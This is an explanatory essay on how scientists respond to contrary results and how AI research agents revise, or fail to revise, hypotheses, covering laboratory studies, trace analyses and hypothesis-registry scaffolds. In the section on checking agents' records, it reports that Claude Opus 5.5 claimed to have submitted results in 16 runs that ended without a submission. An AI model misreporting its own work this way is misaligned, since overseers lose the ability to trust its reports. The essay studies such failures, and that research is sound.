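A scientist who reasons this way and names the more likely explanation will blame the method after every first contrary result. An observer would count no theoretical explanations, even though the scientist sees a one-in-three chance that the theory is wrong. Similarly, the 12% in the 2004 study measures how often the scientists offered a theoretical explanation first, not how strongly they suspected their theories. They might even have blamed the method when they thought the theory was more likely to be wrong, because checking an incubation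 temperature takes far less work than rebuilding a theory.

Repeating the experiment helps if a fault in one run doesn't make a fault in the next more likely, because each further contrary result then doubles the odds again. Repetition helps much less if the fault carries over, as it would if the scientist reused a contaminated reagent. The table continues the example and adds a second case, where a faulty run has a 90% chance of being followed by another.

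| Contrary results in a row | Chance the theory is wrong, if faults are independent | Chance the theory is wrong, if faults usually recur |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 20% |
| 1 | 33% | 33% |
| 2 | 50% | 36% |
| 3 | 67% | 38% |

To learn from a repeat, a scientist should therefore change whatever might be causing the fault. The follow-ups in the 2004 study included exact repeats, modified methods and similar control conditions in other experiments. The published counts combine all three, so we can't tell which kind changed the scientists' minds. Faults that persisted across repeats would explain why the scientists still blamed the method for 33 of the 84 results that replicated.

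The case for suspecting the method first depends on how often experiments are faulty. If only 5% were faulty, a single contrary result would raise the probability that the theory is wrong from 20% to 83%, while the probability that the experiment was faulty would be 21%. Suspecting the method first works well in a laboratory where half the experiments fail, but it would lead to serious mistakes where the method is reliable.

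### Students and the red pill

Fugelsang and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment with 32 participants, who had an average age of 21. The participants judged whether a red pill made people happy. Before seeing any data, they read one of three kinds of description of the pill:

- **Plausible:** the pill raises the level of a brain chemical linked to happiness, as some antidepressants do.
- **Implausible:** the pill stops certain bacteria from multiplying, and research has found no direct link between those bacteria and happiness.
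- **Neutral:** the pill's active ingredients are unknown.

They then saw 40 cases, one at a time. In each, a patient took a red or a blue pill and ended up either happy or neutral. The researchers measured the strength of the evidence as

ΔP = P(happy | red pill) − P(happy | blue pill),

and set it to 0.7 for strong evidence or 0.3 for weak evidence. After 10, 20, 30 and 40 cases, participants rated how probable it was that the red pill caused the happiness, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each participant completed all six combinations of description and evidence.

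Participants paid more attention to the data when the description made an effect plausible. Averaged over the four ratings, strong evidence scored 2.03 points higher than weak evidence for the plausible pills, 1.67 higher for the neutral ones and 1.27 higher for the implausible ones. These differences between descriptions were statistically significant after 10, 20 and 30 cases but not after 40. They shrank because participants got better at distinguishing strong from weak evidence for the implausible pills as cases accumulated. By 40 cases, participants were clearly discounting the data on implausible pills less, but with only 32 people, the lack of a significant difference does not prove that they had stopped.

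When participants expected an effect and the evidence for it was weak, they accepted the disappointing result after a few cases. They needed many more cases to accept strong evidence for an effect when they had expected none. The sense-strand control in the worm experiment was a surprise of the second kind because it produced an effect that the theory ruled out.

The participants could not blame a faulty instrument or redesign the test, so the experiment shows the effect of additional data alone. It does not show that they were wrong to be slow to change their minds. Someone with good reason to think that killing bacteria doesn't affect mood should want more evidence before accepting that it does. *Differences in the Weighting and Choice of Evidence* notes that psychologists and philosophers of science have long asked whether people give their earlier beliefs too much weight in such cases.

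### Early and late, core and auxiliary

In the 1997 chapter, Dunbar reported that whether scientists pursue an anomaly depends on when it appears and whether it contradicts a core or an auxiliary hypothesis. The 2004 counts do not show which anomalies scientists pursue.

| | Contradicts an auxiliary hypothesis | Contradicts a core hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Early in the project | Scientists ignore it | Scientists attend to it |
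| Late in the project | Scientists attend to it | Scientists attend to it |

Dunbar gave no counts for these four cases, so the pattern is best treated as his summary of what he observed. It suggests why undergraduates in psychology experiments look worse than scientists at handling anomalies. The undergraduates' hypotheses are new and nothing else depends on them, and scientists ignore anomalies in that situation too, though not in the others.

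The Bayesian account may explain the effect of timing. At the start of a project, nobody knows whether the technique works, so a contrary result is weak evidence against any hypothesis. After months of successful runs, a fault in the technique is less likely, so the same result is stronger evidence. The account does not explain the extra attention scientists give to core hypotheses. A well-supported core hypothesis is less likely to be wrong than an improvised auxiliary one, so a result that contradicts it is more likely to be an error. But if the core hypothesis is wrong, much more has to change, so the result is worth checking even if it is probably an error.

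Ignoring early failures of auxiliary hypotheses saves time, but it is risky when later work relies on those hypotheses. Hunt's group, for example, had assumed that its plastic cages did not affect the mice. If the group had ignored the jump in chromosome errors among its control animals, it would have misjudged the mutants too. Anyone who plants an anomaly to test an investigator can vary when it appears and what kind of assumption it contradicts.

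### A laboratory that explained little away

In the 2004 study, scientists blamed the method first for 88% of contrary results. But Dunbar had reported in 1997 that scientists in one immunology laboratory made little attempt to explain away 18 unexpected findings. More detailed counts from that laboratory help to explain why the two reports seem to conflict.

*How Scientists Reason* (Baker, 1994) analysed the same four meetings and counted 27 unexpected findings. The presenters had a hypothesis about 18 of these, which are apparently the 18 in Dunbar's chapter. Baker divided the discussion into "reasoning blocks", runs of consecutive statements in which the scientists reasoned about a finding, and classified each block by its purpose. The scientists built theory when they used a finding to propose a biological mechanism, and explained a finding away when they argued, for example, that someone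 had carried out the procedure incorrectly.

| | Blocks building theory | Blocks explaining away | Share explaining away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unexpected findings | 161 | 18 | 10% |
| Expected findings | 33 | 9 | 21% |

The results conflict partly because Fugelsang and colleagues counted one explanation per result at each stage, whereas Baker counted every block of discussion. A scientist can blame a thermometer in one sentence but may need half a meeting to work out a new mechanism. Baker's 18 blocks that explained findings away could each have concerned a different finding, so the scientists might have blamed the method at some point for up to two-thirds of the 27 unexpected findings, even though most of the discussion was about theory. Much of the reasoning was about a core group of four to ten findings.

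The studies also covered different laboratories. The immunology laboratory had 22 postdoctoral researchers, far more than any of the three laboratories in the 2004 study. The four meetings featured only two presenters. Their theories were mostly unfinished, so they were easy to change. One presenter had predicted that a molecule would protect mice from radiation. When it protected one organ better than another, the presenter added the difference to the theory. Baker found that scientists abandoned a theory altogether only twice in the four meetings.

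Scientists can blame the method and still take the result seriously. In the 2004 study, the scientists followed up 69% of contrary results, often by testing whether the supposed fault was real. Baker describes a researcher in the immunology laboratory who tried another technique when the results did not fit the theory, and gave up the theory only when that technique also failed to support it.

These differences may explain the whole conflict, but nobody seems to have checked by coding the same meetings both ways. An independent study would help, because all of these counts come from Dunbar and close collaborators. In The Transmitter's *In memoriam* for Dunbar, who died in May 2026, Fugelsang says he knows of nobody else in the field who has analysed real-world scientific reasoning in such detail.

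Baker also looked at which unexpected findings led to new hypotheses. All six findings that both contradicted the presenter's hypothesis and came from a main experimental condition led to one. Of the 14 that met only one of those criteria, six led to a new hypothesis, as did two of the seven that met neither. The scientists' aims mattered too. One researcher did not pursue a finding with broad theoretical implications because the project's goal was to cure a disease.

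Some findings were dropped because nobody at the meeting could suggest an explanation. This is worrying because evidence that contradicts the group's shared assumptions is likely to look inexplicable at first, since the right explanation lies outside them. Guo and Kemphues could not explain their result either, but they published it, which allowed others to work on it.

### Telling a failed technique from a wrong hypothesis

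With a control condition, scientists can tell whether the method or the hypothesis is at fault without repeating the experiment many times. Baker and Dunbar recorded a discussion of this at an immunology laboratory in Canada. A graduate student they call Ellen suspected that an enzyme was involved in a disease. She was trying to find out which cells in a tissue sample bound a DNA probe for the enzyme, but had not yet got the technique to work. She planned to try several ways of preparing liver and spleen tissue from hamsters.

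The head of the lab asked whether the experiment had a positive control, a sample the probe should definitely bind to. Ellen knew of suitable cells but wanted to concentrate on the tissue first. The head insisted on including the cells in two states, one known to give a signal and one known to give none. Without them, a blank result could mean that the hypothesis was wrong or that the technique had failed, and Ellen would have waited about six weeks for a result she could not interpret.

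Baker and Dunbar (2000), in *Experimental design heuristics for scientific discovery*, call this kind of control a "known standard". The scientist applies the technique to material whose right answer is already known. A "baseline" control repeats the experiment without one key ingredient. In recorded meetings, scientists used known standards when they were worried about error and baselines when they were testing a hypothesis. Science undergraduates made the same distinction when Baker and Dunbar asked them to design experiments.

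Checking an experiment against a known standard can be as informative as repeating it several times. In the earlier example, half of all experiments were faulty. Suppose the check detects 90% of faults and never gives a false alarm. If the experiment passes, the chance that it is faulty falls from 50% to 9%. A single contrary result then raises the probability that the theory is wrong from 20% to 73%. Without the check, three contrary results in a row would raise it slightly less, even if the faults were independent.

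If the known standard fails, the contrary result is weak evidence against the theory, and the scientist should fix the technique. An unexpected result on a baseline is harder to interpret. If the effect appears without the ingredient that is supposed to cause it, the hypothesis may be wrong, or the ingredient may have got in by accident. Guo and Kemphues faced this problem with their sense-strand injection, which served as a baseline. It left out the strand that was supposed to do the silencing, but the gene was silenced anyway.

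Known standards have limits too. Ellen's control would show that the probe worked on those cells, but the probe could still fail on spleen tissue because of how she had prepared the tissue. A control also settles an argument only if everyone agrees that it is working.

The biologists rarely put a failed experiment down to chance. They assumed that something specific had gone wrong and used controls to find out what it was, so when they blamed the method, they were making a claim they could test. Many psychology experiments don't treat error this way. Gorman, for example, warned participants that some of the feedback might be wrong, which gave them a reason for doubt but nothing to investigate.

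### Expected results escape the checks

A faulty experiment can also give the result that the scientist expected. Fugelsang and colleagues report that scientists gave expected results little scrutiny and typically moved on to the next planned experiment. The researchers did not count how often scientists checked the 194 results that matched predictions, so we don't know how much less scrutiny these received than unexpected results.

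In Baker's data, colleagues questioned or commented on the 27 unexpected findings 176 times, or about 6.5 times each, but on the 22 expected findings only 23 times, or about once each. Still, nine blocks of discussion were attempts to explain away the expected findings.

Checking only the contrary results can make a false theory look better supported than it is. Suppose the theory is wrong and a laboratory runs 100 experiments. Half are sound and give contrary results. The other half are faulty and equally likely to come out either way, so 25 give contrary results and 25 give the expected one. If the scientists check only the 75 contrary results and catch every fault, they discard 25 and keep 50. They also keep the 25 faulty results that seem to support the theory, so a third of their remaining evidence favours it. Checking all 100 would have removed that support.

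When time is short, it makes sense to check contrary results first, though not to ignore the expected ones. If the theory in this example were right, every contrary result would be faulty, compared with a third of the expected ones. The biologist Thomas Huxley, whom Fugelsang and colleagues quote, went further than this in 1860, writing that science had taught him to demand stronger evidence for views that suited his preconceptions than for those he had opposed.

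Few people can keep to Huxley's rule once they have seen a result they like, so it is easier to decide on the checks beforehand. If a laboratory includes a known standard in every run, it checks expected and contrary results alike, and the scientists can find out whether the technique worked before they know which hypothesis the result supports.

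## What AI research agents do with evidence against their hypothesis

The laboratory counts depend on what scientists said in front of their colleagues. An AI research agent's trace is a fuller record. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) used traces to find out whether agents change their hypotheses when evidence contradicts them.

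The study appeared in April 2026 and covers more than 25,000 runs in eight domains. In four of them, including molecular simulation, the agent mainly had to carry out a procedure correctly. In three, it had to work out something hidden: which ions a solution contained, how the resistors in a circuit were connected, or what structure an unknown molecule had. The eighth, planning a chemical synthesis, falls in between.

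The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B. Each model worked inside two scaffolds, the software that prompts a model, carries out its tool calls and returns the results. The researchers analysed reasoning only in traces from ReAct, a scaffold that has the model write out its reasoning as it works. They annotated 619 of these traces, according to Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?*.

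### From a trace to a graph

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the annotation in two passes. In the first, it labelled the parts of each trace:

- A hypothesis is a revisable claim about the answer.
- A test is an action that seeks new information.
- Evidence is whatever a tool returns.
- A judgment interprets the evidence and does more than repeat it.
- A commitment is an answer that the agent settles on and will not revise, although the evidence does not yet fully support it.

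In the second pass, it drew arrows between these parts. An arrow can show that a test produced evidence, or that evidence informs or contradicts a hypothesis. An update is an arrow from one hypothesis to its revised version. The researchers then searched the graphs for patterns, such as evidence that no later step uses.

In one trace, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to identify a molecule from its spectra. It proposed an isopropyl ester (the hypothesis) and simulated that molecule's NMR spectrum (the test), in which the size of each peak shows how many hydrogen atoms produce it. The simulated spectrum had a peak for six hydrogens where the measured one had a peak for three (the evidence). The agent wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester" (the judgment), and an arrow in the graph marks the contradiction. The sound next step was to update to a new hypothesis, but the agent wrote that "Simulations are approximations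 and can have errors" and submitted the isopropyl ester (the commitment).

This is error attribution done badly. A simulation may put a peak in slightly the wrong place, but the number of hydrogens follows directly from the proposed structure. The agent also cited a peak split into four as key evidence, but that pattern indicates three neighbouring hydrogens, and an isopropyl group would have six. The biologists Dunbar recorded also usually blamed the method first, but they followed up most of their contrary results. This agent submitted its answer almost immediately, without testing the simulator on a molecule whose spectrum it knew.

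### How often the agents revised

The agents left at least one piece of evidence unused in 68% of the traces. In 71%, they never revised a hypothesis, and in 26% they revised one because evidence refuted it. They used several independent tests on one hypothesis in only 7%. They were better at using evidence to form a hypothesis, which they did in 65%.

| Share of traces with the pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
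|---|---|---|---|
| Some evidence never used | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Some hypothesis never tested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| No hypothesis ever revised | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Hypothesis revised after refutation | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Contradiction left unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Several independent tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that stronger models know more and make fewer procedural mistakes, but that their reasoning has much the same structure. The table only partly supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest of the three, revised after refutation about three times as often as GPT-OSS-120B. The figures for individual models are uncertain, however, because a passage in the same appendix gives 4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 1% for GPT-4o on this measure.

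The 68% figure could also be high even if agents overlooked few of their results, because it counts every trace in which the agent left evidence unused at least once. Longer traces are therefore more likely to be counted. If an agent had an independent 5% chance of overlooking each result, it would overlook at least one in 68% of traces containing 22 results (1 − 0.95²² = 0.68). Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to make the most tool calls, which may be why it has the highest share of traces with unused evidence despite performing best.

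Under the annotation rules, everything a tool returns counts as evidence, even a message confirming that a file was copied. An agent has no reason to mention such a message again. This could explain why unused evidence was most common in the procedural domains, at 82%, compared with 60% in the domains where the agent had to work out something hidden.

Many of the failures consist of missing arrows, and the annotating model was told to leave out any arrow it was unsure of. It also read each trace in overlapping windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss a link between a result and a much later conclusion. Three experts reviewed its annotations of 25 traces and agreed with 95.7% of them. That is good evidence that the arrows it drew were right, but weaker evidence that it drew every arrow it should have. An agent may also drop a hypothesis without saying so in writing, which leaves nothing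 to annotate.

All these problems would make the agents look worse than they were. The isopropyl trace and others like it show that the failure happens, but its true frequency could be well below the published figures.

### Why the agents' 26% is not comparable with the scientists' 61%

In the 2004 laboratory study, scientists arrived at a theoretical explanation for 61% of the contrary results they replicated. Comparing this with the agents' 26% does not establish that scientists change their minds more than twice as often.

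The laboratory figure of 61% is the share of the 84 replicated results that received a theoretical explanation, or 51 results. The agents' figure of 26% is the share of all annotated traces in which they revised a hypothesis, including any traces in which nothing contradicted it. If contrary evidence turned up in only 40% of the traces, the agents revised a hypothesis in 65% of the cases that called for it. The laboratory figure depends just as much on the denominator, since the same 51 explanations are 23% of all 223 contrary results and 12% of all 417 results.

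The two studies also defined a change of mind differently. A scientist only had to consult an existing theoretical model, whereas an agent had to replace one hypothesis with another. The scientists could run further experiments before settling on an explanation, but an agent had to finish the task in 20 to 40 calls to the model. A fair comparison would give scientists and agents the same contrary results and the same chance to follow them up.

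### Is the model or the scaffold at fault?

Ríos-García and colleagues blame the language model itself, and propose rewarding the reasoning process during training. Their main evidence is a statistical analysis of which agents succeeded at which tasks. Differences in the models' reasoning ability, which they measured with separate questions, accounted for 41.4% of the variation the analysis explained. Differences between domains and difficulty levels accounted for 30.1%, and the choice of scaffold for 1.5%.

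The researchers also inserted steps from an earlier run into some agents' conversations before the agents began. In procedural work such as building a machine-learning pipeline, one or two steps from a successful run raised the success rate. When the task was to identify ions or molecules, early steps did not help, and agents improved only when they received nearly all of a successful run. Receiving nearly all of a failed run cut the success rate in these tasks to 12% or less. Agents that inherit a mistaken line of reasoning apparently seldom recover from it.

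Both analyses measured task success, so they do not show what determines how often an agent revises a hypothesis. Both scaffolds were also simple, and neither required the agent to keep a list of rival hypotheses or say how confident it was in each. The 1.5% therefore shows that the choice between these two scaffolds made little difference, but it does not show whether a more demanding one would help.

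### Newer models

All three models are well behind those of late 2026. Science News reported that the benchmark had not yet been tried on reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, although GPT-OSS-120B produces some such reasoning. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers*, a September 2026 review, found that almost all controlled evaluations of research agents used models older than GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, and found no later results on those tests. Nobody appears to have repeated the trace study on current models since then. This gap matters because models are improving fast. On one test of scientific work that the review cites, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 10% and GPT-6 Astra 65%.

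Other tests from autumn 2026 do present newer models with evidence that conflicts with what they were given or already believed. *SciResearch-Eval* (2026) includes tasks in which the physics supplied to the agent lacks a mechanism that affects the data. Claude Opus 5.5 named the missing mechanism in 35% of runs at its default level of reasoning effort, 65% at the high level, and 92% and 93% at the two highest. This model therefore failed largely because it reasoned too little. Longer reasoning is not always enough, however. Qwen3.8 wrote about as much by default as Opus 5.5 did at its maximum, but its answers included the true explanation in only 38% of these cases. GPT-6 Astra instead designed experiments whose results the flawed simulator could still explain.

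Prior knowledge can also keep an agent from following evidence it can read. *Are We Measuring Scientific Intelligence?* (2026) altered the data in ten genetics tasks so that they no longer pointed to the known answer. Claude Opus 5.5 followed the altered data in 60% of runs when the genes had their real names and in 100% when they had neutral labels. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the figures were 53% and 93%. Each figure comes from only 30 runs. Distrusting data that contradict years of research can be reasonable, but an agent that does so should report the conflict rather than just give the textbook answer.

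*DISCERN* (2026) scored models from 0 to 100 on several aspects of scientific work. GPT-4.1 scored 31 for recognising problems in an analysis, and the seven newer models scored between 61 and 86. The models differed far more in their willingness to commit to a hypothesis, where Claude Opus 5 scored 81 and GPT-6 Astra scored 5. Researchers cannot see an agent revise a hypothesis it never stated, so a trace study like the one from April could rate Astra poorly however well Astra used the evidence.

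On open research problems, agents still sometimes recognise a failure without acting on it. *Into the Unknown* (2026) describes agents that accepted results despite contradictory evidence. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol acknowledged that it had not met its scientific objectives but wrote the paper anyway. It reported the shortfall, which is better than hiding it, but it had no time limit and could have tried another approach.

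### When the answer key was wrong

On well-defined problems, the best models are now extremely accurate, regardless of how they revise their hypotheses. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished calculations collected from theoretical physicists. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less. GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and software tools, got 49 of the 50 final answers right.

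Astra's score was lower at first. The researchers then rechecked the answers they had marked wrong, consulted the physicists who had supplied the problems, and found subtle errors in several of the physicists' solutions. Astra's answer was correct in each of these cases.

In this case the researchers, not the model, had to handle an anomaly. Astra's answer conflicted with an answer key they assumed was right, so they first blamed Astra, then checked, and finally changed the key. As models become more reliable, a mismatch becomes stronger evidence against the key. But rechecking only the mismatches has the same weakness as checking only contrary results in a laboratory, because it cannot reveal an error that the model and the expert share.

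These corrections show that Astra calculated correctly where experts had made mistakes, but nobody challenged its answers during the test, so they do not show how it responds to contrary evidence. The one problem it missed, which every other agent also missed, comes closer to testing that. It gives a curve and asks for the equation that would produce it. Chandra and colleagues kept this problem because researchers sometimes have to find the physics behind imprecise data, and may have to bend some rules to do so. Claude Opus 5.5 failed another problem because it used starting values from a published paper instead of the different ones in the prompt, much as the agents in the genetics tasks preferred what they already knew. Each agent attempted the set only once under each condition, so single failures like these are suggestive at best.

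Chandra and colleagues stress that a physicist reaches a concrete calculation only late in the research, after choosing a theory and a question. In their experience, current agents are not good at switching to a related question when the original one proves too hard, though they say they cannot quantify this.

### Making agents record what they believe

Several groups have built scaffolds that require an agent to state its hypotheses and keep them up to date. *Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) introduced the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol, in which the agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with an observable prediction and a probability that the hypothesis is true. After a test, the agent attaches the result, notes whether it supports or refutes the hypothesis, and states a new probability with a reason. For computational results, the probability can change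 only if the agent certifies that the method was sound.

The agent can mark a hypothesis as supported only if its probability is at least 0.8, and as refuted only if it is 0.2 or less. If no further test is possible, the agent shelves the hypothesis and gives a reason. It cannot delete or overwrite earlier entries.

Takahara and Mizoguchi asked agents running on GPT-5.5 to work out which crystal structures a particular computer model of atomic forces favours, and why. In one run, the agent assigned a probability of 0.50 to an explanation based on the electrons of certain metal atoms, then lowered it to 0.14 after testing. The probability of a revised version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and the agent then looked for the cause elsewhere in the crystal. The isopropyl trace contained no revision of this kind.

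One comparison included three runs by an agent using a protocol with a registry and three by an agent that made and revised plans but had no registry. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on updating beliefs. With the protocol, the step after a piece of evidence was a belief update 78% of the time. Much of this difference follows from the design, because the protocol prompts the agent for a new probability whenever it attaches evidence. The comparison also did not measure whether the protocol led to better answers.

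Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *EvoSCM*, did compare answers, using simulated worlds with known laws. Their agent expresses each hypothesis as a structural causal model, which sets out which variables affect which and gives equations for calculating the outcome of an experiment. It keeps about six rival models and repeats the following cycle:

1. For each model, infer the hidden conditions that would best explain the results so far.
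2. Choose an experiment for which the models' predictions differ most.
3. Record every model's prediction before running the experiment.
4. Compare the predictions with the result, and write rules describing what each model failed to explain.
5. Revise the models, changing numbers and equations first and adding or removing causes only if the evidence requires it.
6. Check each revised model against all earlier results, and discard any that fail.

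In one world, the agent began by assuming a force that weakened in proportion to distance. This assumption predicted too strong a force at intermediate distances, so the agent added a factor that weakened it further. It later made another change to fix the remaining errors at short range and arrived at the true law.

Across 22 worlds with invented physics, the system raised GPT-5.5's score for explaining the hidden mechanism from 52% to 75%. It also cut prediction error about a hundredfold and needed fewer experiments. Because the model was the same, these gains show that a scaffold can matter a great deal, despite the 1.5% figure in the April study.

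Zhao and colleagues then removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. The score fell to 48%, slightly below that of the plain agent, when hypotheses were written in ordinary prose, and to 47% when experiments were chosen at random. Letting the agent rewrite its models without the structured revision steps lowered the score only to 71%. The benefit therefore came mainly from hypotheses precise enough to calculate with and experiments that could distinguish between them. All the tests were simulations, where experiments are easy to run and the true answer is available for scoring.

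*Steering Automated Scientific Discovery via Audited Epistemic Exploration* (Yu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) addresses the further problem that the right hypothesis may not be on the agent's list. After each experiment, the paper's system, EpiCompass, has the agent label every result so far as supporting, conflicting with or irrelevant to each hypothesis, and divide its belief among the hypotheses accordingly. The agent uses conflicts that no hypothesis resolves as starting points for new hypotheses, drafting four candidates at a time and adding the most promising to the list. Before it submits an answer, it reviews the whole record and can run more experiments.

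The researchers tested EpiCompass on altered versions of physical laws, using a small model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Without EpiCompass, the agent recognised a conflict but failed to revise its belief in 15.7% of 243 traces. The rate fell to 9.5% with EpiCompass. Claims that the agent's own data did not support fell from 25.1% to 19.8%, and the share of laws the agent recovered rose from 47% to 61%.

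The researchers also removed the agent's components one after another. In the physics tasks, removing belief updates lowered the share of laws recovered by 3.2 percentage points, removing the final review lowered it by another 3.1, and removing the choice among new candidates lowered it by another 6.8. On a set of enzyme reactions, removing belief updates accounted for 11.1 of the 14.8 points lost. Keeping track of beliefs helped in both cases, but considering new explanations mattered more in the physics tasks.

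### Does a record make a change of belief justified?

Yu and colleagues note that a change of belief is not necessarily progress. An agent can follow every rule of a registry and still revise its beliefs too much or in the wrong direction.

In Takahara and Mizoguchi's study, the agent ran two tests and then raised the probability of one hypothesis about crystal structure from 0.45 to 0.83, or from odds of 0.82 to 4.9. By Bayes' rule, that change is right only if the two results together were about six times as likely if the hypothesis was true as if it was false. The agent chose the new probability without calculating this ratio, and it also certified its own tests. Someone still has to check the change, but the registry lets a reader see and question it, which would be hard with an ordinary trace.

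Every hypothesis in the record that started with a probability above 0.7 ended up supported, which is suspicious. Takahara and Mizoguchi point out that the agent may have given high probabilities only to hypotheses that deserved them, or may have tested the hypotheses it rated highly too leniently. To tell which, a researcher would need many hypotheses known to be true or false, to check whether about 80% of those the agent rated at 0.8 were true. Takahara and Mizoguchi suggest having a separate program or a second agent validate the evidence.

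Agents' statements about their own work are sometimes false, so an independent check is worthwhile. In *SciResearch-Eval*, 33 of Claude Opus 5.5's 198 runs at maximum effort reached the input limit and ended without a submission. In 16 of those 33, the agent stated that it had submitted its results.

Predictions recorded in advance, as in EvoSCM, are easier to check than stated probabilities. But a hypothesis can predict well and still be wrong about the mechanism. With a stronger model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, EpiCompass cut the prediction error on the invented worlds tenfold, while the score for explaining them fell from 0.54 to 0.51.

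In *Can AI Scientists Change Their Minds?*, Chauhan (2026) gave a Claude Code agent data from worlds that obey slightly altered versions of familiar laws. The familiar drag law makes drag proportional to speed, but in one world it was proportional to speed to the power of 1.6. In one run, the agent's analysis favoured a power of about 1.54, but the agent chose the familiar law because it was simpler. The laws submitted in all five drag runs, including this one, passed the prediction test, but only one run recovered the true mechanism.

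The pattern was the opposite for gravity, where the agent correctly abandoned the inverse-square law in four of five runs. In one run, it did so because the orbit's closest point shifted from one revolution to the next, which an inverse-square force between two bodies would not cause. But only one of the five submitted laws passed the prediction test, possibly because small errors in the other numbers built up over several orbits. Chauhan had attempted only 23 of 60 planned runs, and two of the completed ones used unaltered laws, so the results do not show how much familiarity with the usual laws misleads an agent.

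## How an explanation is rebuilt around an anomaly

Chauhan's agent submitted the familiar drag law although its own analysis had produced a better one. In other cases, nobody has thought of the right explanation yet, and investigators cannot find it by weighing the existing candidates more carefully. They have to change an assumption that all the candidates share. Dunbar recorded a meeting in which one laboratory did this, and the 1997 chapter follows the discussion from the odd result to the new theory.

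### How one mechanism became two

A postdoctoral researcher in the immunology laboratory was studying how B-cells, a type of immune cell, cause autoimmune disease. Dunbar changed the names of the diseases and mechanisms to keep the laboratory anonymous, so the account is more reliable about the reasoning than about the biology.

Everyone in the laboratory assumed that each type of B-cell is attracted to one organ and starts the disease when it arrives. A single mechanism therefore explained both how the cells got in and why the organ became diseased. The researcher compared a disease of the heart with a disease of the joints, two sites that normally keep B-cells out. The heart-disease cells should have gone to the heart and the joint-disease cells to the joints, but the researcher found both types in both places.

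The head of the laboratory asked how this could happen, and the researcher did not know. The head then narrowed the question to what the two types of cell had in common that could let them into the heart. The researcher remembered a colleague's experiments and inferred by analogy that both types carried the same chemical modification. The group built a causal explanation on this inference, but it left other parts of the results unexplained.

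In a second round of discussion, the group gave up the shared assumption. They proposed that one mechanism lets a cell into an organ and another starts the disease, and then worked out what each might be. One postdoctoral researcher applied the new model to the human disease that the animal work was meant to represent, and the group adjusted the model to fit. The revised model had consequences for whole classes of autoimmune disease, and the group shouted with excitement.

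Dunbar likens this kind of change to the separation of heat from temperature, which earlier scientists had treated as one thing. Under the old assumption, the researchers could ask only which organ attracts a given cell. Once they distinguished entry from disease, they could see that a cell might enter an organ without making it ill, which explained the strange result.

The group reached its explanation before running any of the follow-up experiments that colleagues then suggested, so the excitement came from how well the model fitted existing results. Lakatos would have wanted to see the model's new predictions come true. The case is also unusual because scientists in this laboratory seldom abandoned a theory altogether, even though, by Dunbar's count, 8 of the 10 unexpected findings that contradicted a hypothesis led to a new hypothesis.

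### Where the new idea comes from

Dunbar counted 99 analogies in 16 meetings across the four laboratories. Only two came from outside biology, and the scientists used both to explain something to colleagues. Popular accounts of discovery, by contrast, often feature an analogy from a distant field, such as Ernest Rutherford picturing the atom as a solar system. When forming a hypothesis, the scientists in these laboratories mostly drew on other organisms. Someone studying a malaria gene, for example, might look up a similar gene in clams and ask whether it did the same job. In 31 cases, scientists had found the comparison by searching a database for genes with a similar sequence, so they did not have to rely on memory.

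Before scientists can look for an analogy, they have to describe what they have seen. In *From Dipsy-Doodles to Streaming Motions*, Trickett, Fu and colleagues (2000) examined the words that the two astronomers studying the ring galaxy and two neuropsychologists looking at brain scans used. The scientists introduced most anomalies in everyday language, such as "blob" or "dipsy-doodle" (78% in astronomy and 77% in the brain study), but introduced more than half of the expected features in technical terms. As the astronomers kept discussing the features that interested them most, the share of technical references rose from 27% to 48%.

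A technical term often implies an explanation, so a plain word for a shape may help keep other explanations open. But the scientists may have used plain words only because they lacked better ones for something they did not understand, and the study did not test whether the plain words helped. Posit had a similar aim when it tried to make language models describe a plot before interpreting it, but this did not solve the problem in general.

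How people work out an explanation also varies with field and experience. In two in vivo studies from 2009, physicists resolved anomalies by mental simulation, imagining how a process would unfold. Expert meteorologists mentally manipulated the weather image, while novices compared one image with another. When Eugenio Alberdi and colleagues gave botanists a plant that did not fit the category they had been forming, the botanists searched their theoretical knowledge for a different category that would include it. These cases share no single mental operation, which matters for claims that AI systems cannot reframe a problem because they lack one particular human ability.

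### Making the surprise the goal

Dunbar also studied reframing in a controlled experiment. The task was based on Jacques Monod and François Jacob's 1961 discovery of how the bacterium *E. coli* controls the enzymes that digest lactose. Certain genes inhibit production of the enzymes until lactose is present. In *Scientific Reasoning Strategies in a Simulated Molecular Genetics Environment* (1989), Dunbar asked 20 undergraduates to find this mechanism by running experiments on a computer. He reported a fuller version in 1993.

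The training misled the students. They practised on genes that worked by activation, where one gene switches others on. They then had to find out how three new genes, called I, P and O, controlled enzyme production. All 20 began by assuming that at least one of the new genes was an activator. If so, removing it should have stopped production.

No such result was possible. A normal bacterium produced half as much enzyme as the nutrient it received. Without the I gene it produced 876 units, and without the O gene 527, however much nutrient the student supplied. Removing the P gene changed nothing. Experiments without nutrient gave the clearest clue, because a normal bacterium then produced no enzyme, while one missing the I or O gene still did. On average, the students ran only 3 of their 16 experiments without nutrient.

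The students responded to the failed prediction in three ways:

- Six kept looking for an activator and changed their rules for interpreting evidence until the results seemed to show one.
- Others also kept looking for an activator, and worked through the possible experiments in search of the result they wanted.
- The rest dropped that goal and tried to find out why production had gone up.

All five students who discovered inhibition had made explaining the surprising result their goal. They did not take significantly more time or run significantly more experiments than the others. Participants who adopted this goal in the 1993 version also tended to find the mechanism.

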